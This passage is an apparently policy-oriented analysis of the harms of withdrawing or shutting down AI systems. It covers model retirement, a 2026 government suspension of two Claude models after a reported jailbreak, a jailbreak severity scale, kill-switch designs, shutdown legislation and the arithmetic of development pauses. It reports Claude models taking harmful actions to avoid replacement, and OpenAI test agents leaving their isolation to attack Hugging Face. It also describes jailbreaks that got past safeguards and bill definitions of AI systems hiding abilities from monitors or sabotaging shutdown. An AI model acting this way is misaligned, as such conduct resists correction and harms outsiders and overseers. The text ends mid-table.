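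*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) makes the related argument that later safety updates become politically or commercially difficult when users are attached to a model. The users who protested in August 2025 got GPT-4o back within days. If OpenAI had removed it for safety reasons, the same pressure would have pushed the company to restore a dangerous model.

### Patients and disabled people

The studies above provide little evidence about people who use a model to manage an illness or disability, but there is reason to expect that some would be badly hurt. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. Users of GPT-4o described it as a substitute for a therapist. A blind person may rely on an app that describes images from her phone's camera, and not know which company's model the app uses.

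Even a substitute can be dangerous for these users. If the old model read the dose on a medicine bottle correctly 99% of the time and its replacement does so 95% of the time, the replacement makes five times as many mistakes, although most users would notice no difference. The app's maker should test the replacement on the tasks its users depend on before switching, and it needs advance notice from the model's developer to do so.

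### Notice, migration and stored models

AI developers give business customers more protection than ordinary users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it gave about two weeks' notice but let companies that had built products on the model keep using fixed copies. Organisations with Enterprise or Edu accounts can turn on some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The GPT-5.1 models, released in November 2025, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

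This arrangement suits people whose loss is mainly work, since a company can use the time to test a new model and rewrite its instructions. People who are attached to a model mostly have ordinary accounts, and it is not clear that more notice would help them. It might let them say goodbye, or it might only prolong their distress. Nobody seems to have compared the reactions to the sudden removal in August 2025 with those to the announced one in February 2026.

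Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that when it retires a model, users who value it have to switch to another and researchers can no longer continue studying it. It advises customers to test their applications on newer models well before the old one's retirement date. The company says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes its explanation that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number.

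In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) cites both the interests of users and a safety concern, because in tests some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. The company also interviews models before retiring them, partly out of concern for their welfare. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the whole process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

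A developer that keeps a model's weights can reverse a mistaken withdrawal, whereas the slaughter of a healthy herd is permanent. Users still lose access in the meantime because they cannot run the model themselves, and Anthropic has said only that it hopes to make past models available again. These policies are also designed for cases where the developer chooses the date. They offer little to customers when a government orders a model offline immediately, as happened in June 2026, unless those customers already have a working substitute.

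## The government-ordered suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. The government order that took them offline came three days later. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests, especially ones that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

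### From Amazon's report to the order

Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies. At least five more companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

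Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all its customers.

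### How an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick used an export-law power that lets his department tell a single company by confidential letter that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. His order covered everyone, anywhere in the world, who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country.

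The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Any request it answered could have violated the order, so the only safe way to comply was to refuse everyone. The order had extended a regulation about a few countries' military intelligence to all foreigners, and in practice Americans lost access to the models too.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic could have followed the order exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian programmer could not. The total shutdown gave more protection against misuse than the order as written would have, but it did much more harm to people who were not misusing the models.

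The order probably included Mythos 5 because of an earlier dispute, since Amazon's finding, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, makes no difference to a model released without most of them. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials reportedly suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. SK Telecom, which some reports named, said there was no basis for linking it to China. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives. But officials could have a doubtful organisation removed from the list, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had already cut off one telecommunications firm at the government's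 request.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but not the weights, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. That risk is real, but it also applies to other companies' models.

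### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued from the first evening that the finding was minor. After two weeks of review, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws. It also reported that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these results are right, the suspension prevented almost none of the harm that Amazon's report described, because a hacker who lost access to Fable 5 could get the same help from another model.

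Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose, did the comparison itself, although anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat it. The result shows that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing special, but it does not rule out that someone could have obtained more by similar means.

The government has published no assessment to counter this. The administration described the source of the jailbreak report as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such assessments.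 According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports their view correctly, it weakens the government's case, since the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

Amazon's only public comment is that governments often ask its advice on security and that it does not share the details. Its warning that a jailbreak exists is more credible because Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a financial reason to stay quiet. But the warning does not establish how serious the jailbreak is.

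Outside experts mostly criticized the order. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what Amazon's researchers had written. She had read their report, though Anthropic had given it to her. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration to take over a machine with ransomware.

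The best independent evidence for the government's side comes from the UK AI Security Institute. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that the institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. In April the institute had taken six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of request, but the government did not suspend that model. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. The distinction makes sense because a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model can do more damage.

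On the public evidence, Amazon's finding did not justify a suspension of nearly three weeks. A pause of a few days is easier to defend because the model was new, so a pause would have done little harm and the threshold for action was low. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". Outside testers have made similar complaints about the industry. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers listen to testers but contest the severity of the findings and set their own timetables for fixes.

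Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model for each jailbreak would stop all new releases. That is a good argument against long suspensions, but not against a pause just long enough to find out whether weaker models can do the same thing. Anthropic had compared the results with other models' abilities by the evening of 12 June, and CAISI could have repeated the comparison over the following days.

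### What customers lost

The clearest claim of loss comes from Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, saying it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its development and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion had a reason to state these allegations strongly, because it had signalled that it would ask for an injunction (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026), and courts normally grant one only to prevent harm that money cannot repair later.

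Fable 5 had been available for little more than three days, as Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* pointed out, so few customers could have built much around it. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. In the formula for withdrawing a service, the number of users was large, but nearly all of them had a close substitute. The exceptions were companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model and had no fallback, a risk that National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned about.

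People who defend computer systems may have lost more. Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). That is about 1,000 a day, so a complete two-week stop would have delayed about 15,000 discoveries. The actual number was probably much smaller, because the order did not name the earlier Mythos model that partners had used since April. A late discovery also does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw first.

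### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Using such a list on 12 June would have been a much narrower measure, at least for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already vetted.

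Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming. It has not said how much more often. When the filter stops a request, Opus 4.8 responds instead, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

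The 99% figure measures protection against one known technique, so it is weak evidence of protection against new ones. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, then the filter prevents almost no harm while making the model worse for programmers. Its main benefit to users may have been getting the controls lifted. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, whose publisher discloses a tie to Amazon, reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become more restricted.

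The order also changed what customers and developers expect. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) quotes a company founder who advises customers to plan for a second model in their contracts. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they do not cooperate with the government before release. That may make developers more careful, but it could also discourage a company from reporting a jailbreak of a rival's or partner's model if it expects a shutdown to follow.

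By October Anthropic had expanded a programme that gives verified security professionals three levels of access with fewer automatic blocks. In its tests of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, filters stopped all 50 attempts at hacking exercises by an unverified user. Four attempts succeeded at the lowest level of verified access, and 34 succeeded at the middle level. The programme checks an organisation's work and credentials, which are better evidence of how it will use a model than its employees' nationality.

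### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale combines four ratings into a score from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

| Rating | Low score | High score |
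|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools or weaker models can do the same | the model speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | works for a narrow task | works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | takes skilled prompting and many retries | works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | takes specialist knowledge to find | already public |

A finding with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other ratings. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would get that rating. Anthropic thus helped write a scale that would clear its own withdrawn model, so it matters who does the scoring. Reviewers can raise the calculated score but never lower it, which limits how lenient they can be.

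Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools is the right way to judge whether withdrawing one model would avert any harm, but a poor way to judge the danger from all models together. As ordinary models get better at hacking, each new jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do and so scores lower.

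CNAS proposes a similar scale but would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. CNAS would also match the response to the jailbreak's severity, from repairing the safeguard to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Anthropic's draft gives guidance on how a developer should respond, but not on when a government should step in.

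Neither proposal had become an agreed standard by November 2026. That month the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rank software flaws.

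## Emergency shutdown of AI systems and the damage it could do

The June 2026 order took two of Anthropic's models offline, but the company's other models kept running. An emergency shutdown can do much wider damage, because people with no connection to an AI system may rely on the same computers, networks and power.

### Where a system can be stopped

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a shutdown by the level at which someone intervenes, the "owner" who has technical control at that level, and the action the owner takes. The table applies this scheme to five levels.

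| Level | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action | What else stops in the broad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | developer, or a cloud company reselling access | suspend one user | suspend a whole class of users | those users' harmless work |
| Model | developer, or whoever hosts the model | disable one ability | stop all replies | every product built on the model |
| Data centre | the site's operator | disconnect one chip | switch off the site | other customers' websites, records and models |
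| Network | internet providers, data-centre operators | block one address | cut off a region | payments, calls and remote work there |
| Power | electricity company, or the site's operator | cut one building's supply | black out an area | heating, water pumps and, once backup runs out, hospitals |

Cutting the power to a data centre that only trains new models might disrupt fewer people than switching off one popular model, so the damage depends on more than the level at which a shutdown happens. Feldgoise and colleagues say policymakers should look for the least disruptive action that would halt the incident, which requires knowing where the incident comes from, who controls the switch and how to reach them. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a criminal who misuses a commercial model. Stopping an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that has left its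 test environment without its developer knowing may require several broader measures at once.

Stopping an AI system in one place is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," says Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026). He calls stopping one worldwide "almost impossible". In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate controls at the data centre, such as switching off chips, as technically ready. They judge that mechanisms inside the chips, and software that restricts particular operations, lack working prototypes. These ratings are preliminary, but they suggest that an authority acting without the developer's help could more easily turn off chips than stop one kind of work on them.

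### Three classes of severity

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt. It covers only loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

In Class 0, responders disrupt at most one data centre. In Class 1, they restrict critical infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks or disabling autonomous robots. In Class 2, they also shut down power and production, with "catastrophic collateral damage accepted to prevent existential outcome". Gruetzemacher expects this to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

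The classes don't increase evenly in scale. He thinks an incident too large for one data centre would rarely be confined to two or three, so responders might have to go straight from a local measure to a regional or national one.

For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system is working against its operators, he wants officials to escalate deliberately, with more senior people authorising each step. He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. He also wants very high confidence before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, but admits that it may not be available quickly.

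Under Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class, the class's threshold should roughly equal the damage its measures would do, so the measures are warranted once the damage from the incident exceeds that figure. This resembles the action threshold, p × e × H > C, but leaves out the probability (p) and the share of the harm that a shutdown can still prevent (e).

Suppose a Class 1 shutdown would cost $50 billion. One incident has already done $60 billion of damage and is almost over, so a shutdown would prevent very little. Another has done $1 billion of damage but will do $500 billion more if it continues. Because the rule compares the cost of a shutdown with the damage already done, it approves the shutdown in the first case and rejects it in the second, when it should do the opposite. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher compares the cost with the threat, which is the better test for every class.

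A shutdown also does more damage the longer it lasts. He argues that responders have to remove the threat before they restore services, or the same danger will return. If they cannot tell whether they have removed it, they may have to leave networks or power off for much longer than the original incident lasted.

### The last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways governments might respond to a rogue AI that has spread across the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. All three could badly hurt the people they are meant to protect.

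A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power equipment over a very wide area. The pulse cannot be aimed to avoid hospitals or water pumps. Repair crews would need communications and spare parts that the pulse might also have destroyed. Another nuclear power could mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would leave buildings and machines intact but stop much of the work done in them or with them. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital networks for days could cause severe shortages, since supply chains depend on those networks. Responders would also lose their easiest way to coordinate. Vermeer considers a complete global shutdown especially difficult, and a partial one could cause much of the same damage without stopping the rogue system.

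One kind of specialised AI would hunt the rogue system, and another would multiply and compete with it for computing resources, taking them from everyone else too. Gruetzemacher thinks the first kind would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue system, in which case governments would be releasing a second hazard to deal with the first.

In the threshold formula, these options have a very large C and an unknown e. Vermeer's paper is preliminary, and he told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

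### When one protective component fails everywhere

No government has carried out a broad shutdown of AI, so the best evidence of the damage one might do comes from accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from hackers, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

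CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix had some interest in a high figure, but its estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and most of the world.

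A shutdown of AI data centres would be different, because those computers run far fewer everyday services than computers in offices and at airport desks. This difference will shrink as hospitals and electricity companies rely more on AI. The comparison already shows that the damage from a stoppage can depend more on the restart than on how long the original fault lasted.

Some proposed AI switches could fail in the same way. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit breaker to leave its system disconnected. Both ideas make a switch harder to defeat. But if a single office sent Nitzberg's message to every chip, one fault there could stop them all.

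Let f be the chance each year of an accidental stop, and p the chance each year of an emergency in which the switch is needed. The switch is worth installing when

p × (e × H − C) > f × C

If an emergency shutdown costs $5 billion and an accidental one happens once in 20 years on average, the accidents cost $250 million a year. If a real emergency comes once in a thousand years, the shutdown switch has to prevent more than $255 billion of harm in that emergency to make up for the accidents and the cost of the real shutdown. A catastrophe could easily do more harm than that, so the switch could still be worthwhile, but cutting the accident rate would make the case much stronger.

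### What OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agents included a model OpenAI had not yet released.

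The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The company could have stopped its test at any time, but nobody there knew that it needed stopping, so a better shutdown switch would not have helped without better monitoring.

OpenAI then contained the agents. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it later paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its newest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. These halts affected the company's own research, so its customers probably noticed little apart from a longer wait for new models. In the formula for withdrawing a service, N, the number of people who depend on it, was close to zero. A long pause was therefore reasonable even though nobody was certain how much harm it would prevent.

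An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that shutting down everything to stop one misbehaving agent would do more damage than the agent. He recommends that companies track which passwords and network connections each agent can use, so they can revoke one without touching the rest. This is good advice for ordinary companies and would have suited the Hugging Face test, but it helps less when nobody knows which agent is responsible.

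### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the system's replies, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

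The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, none of which counts if it happens in structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
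- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second kind requires any harm, so the government can act on a warning sign before people die. But the wording is very broad. A coding assistant that ignored an instruction while working on a hospital's software could count as a loss of control, even if a technician fixed the problem in a minute. Gruetzemacher's definition covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

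The exception for testing might exclude the incident that drew attention to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked. The bill limits its definition of red-teaming, which is testing that simulates attacks, to controlled environments, but it does not define "other structured testing". The sponsors could remove the doubt by stating that the exception never applies to harm to outsiders.

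Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August.

#### Proportionate to what?

The bill would require the Secretary to consider a graduated response when writing the rules, with measures that include slowing a system down, restricting one of its abilities, suspending or shutting down the whole system, and moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. After considering these things, she could still leave them out of the final rules.

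The emergency power, by contrast, requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", and the bill does not mention the disruption that the order would cause. In the terms of the threshold formula, the Secretary must consider the hazard when she issues an order, but she need only have considered C when she wrote the rules. A serious incident could therefore seem to justify a full shutdown while thousands of hospitals were using the system. A court might read "proportionate" to cover disruption, but it would be simpler to add that to the bill. The section on orders also refers to the list of stopping powers, which does not include moving users to a backup, so nothing prompts the Secretary to order that, although she could.

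#### Notice and appeal

A company that receives an order must notify each operator and user of the order and how it might affect them, as far and as soon as practicable. It need not warn them before switching the system off. Many of the people affected may never hear from the company, because it may know who makes an app built on its model but not who uses the app.

The company must also preserve the model's weights, so a mistaken shutdown could be reversed. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and she has five days to decide, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If she does not answer, that counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

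Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense, because a company could otherwise delay any shutdown just by objecting. But the official who gave the order also hears the first appeal, and the order has no expiry date. Users who lose the service cannot use this appeal. If the order lapsed after a week unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh evidence, it would still stop a fast-moving incident, and she would have to justify the shutdown's continuing harm.

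### Who should hold the switch

Supporters of the bill say that current law does not guarantee that companies can stop their own systems. In the statement announcing it, quoted by Roll Call, Lieu said that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Vermeer adds a reason not to leave the decision to companies, which lose money and customers when they shut down a system. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," he told Hall. But the government has the opposite problem, because an official who orders a shutdown bears little of the loss. Giving officials this power makes shutdowns more likely, both when they are needed and when they are not.

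Critics doubt that one switch would be enough. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that the metaphor is "reductive", because AI runs on many connected technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School described a set of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and said companies need to set policies in advance for using them. These objections are reasons to distrust the title of H.R. 9917 but not to reject the bill, which includes several measures short of shutdown.

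On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress begins on 3 January and unpassed bills lapse. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party won majorities in both chambers in November. But Republicans still hold the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain.

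#### Rival bills and California's order

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and prohibit AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders argues that a society racing towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. The bill is also in committee.

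The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, instead concentrates on overseeing the most advanced models. As introduced, it would stop states from adding obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. Feldgoise and colleagues list two more American proposals for kill switches, a Senate bill (S. 5417) and one from Representative Tom Kean.

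California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Because a governor's order mainly directs state agencies, California would probably need a new law to make private developers install one. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the state might also have less freedom to require outside audits.

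#### Britain's refusal

In the British debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister shut down AI systems or data centres that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The government would have given operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. Unlike H.R. 9917, this would have let operators object before a shutdown, but a fast-moving emergency might leave no time for it.

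In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, arguing that the government had no clear legal authority to direct an emergency shutdown. The government refused on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) includes the objection that Britain would remain at the mercy of systems built in the United States.

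This is a strong argument against cutting British users off from an American model, which would harm them and do little to the model. It does not apply to Sobel's proposal to shut down data centres in Britain. As Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group Control AI backed Sobel, points out, stopping an attack that was running from a British building could help even if the developer were abroad. A narrower power covering only systems running in British data centres would meet much of the government's objection.

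The government has chosen to collect information instead. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill now lets the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but Miller, in *Cyber security*, reports that a minister could not immediately give MPs an example of such an incident. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complains in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government's October pledges included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Better information would make any later shutdown more precise, but during an emergency ministers would still depend on companies agreeing to act.

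## Pauses and moratoria on AI development

A pause in AI development stops work on the next system, while an emergency shutdown stops one that people already use. Most of the people who lose out from a pause are therefore waiting for something they don't yet have, and who they are depends on who orders the pause.

A developer can pause its own training. It then pays for idle staff and computers and may lose ground to rivals, while its customers keep the models they have and wait longer for better ones. Several companies can instead agree to slow down together. The members then don't fall behind one another, but a company that stays out gains on all of them, and every member's customers wait longer for better models. A government can also impose a legal moratorium, which binds careful and careless developers alike. A moratorium can apply to data centres rather than models. Guggenheim (2026)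 reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July 2026 that a push for such a moratorium was becoming mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives.

If more advanced AI would cure diseases, any long delay in developing it would also harm sick people everywhere, including those who have never used AI.

### The arithmetic of delay

Let T be the length of a delay in years and B the benefit the world forgoes for each year it waits. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and d the amount by which the delay lowers its probability. The delay is worthwhile when

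d × L > T × B

This is the action threshold again, with d in place of p × e and T × B as the response harm.

The benefits and harms of a pause can both be measured in deaths. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. A one-year delay would then lead to 31 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the delay cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, from 10% to 9% for example, it would save 82 million lives on average. If it cut the probability by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8.2 million, fewer than the 31 million lost.

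The two cases differ only in d, and the break-even point is about 0.4 percentage points. Even if AI prevented every death, the break-even point would rise only to about 0.8, and the first delay would still be worthwhile. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends mainly on how much safer a year of waiting would make AI, which nobody has measured.

Delaying AI development could increase total risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a superintelligent AI could reduce other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and to raise it otherwise.

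### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die without it. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would let them live about 1,400 years. Launching it now gives people more expected years of life than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%.

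This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The model also compares launching now with never launching, although many people who want a pause would accept a launch later, once it was safer.

Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

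t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 20%.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay if 2.5% of people die each year | Best delay if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
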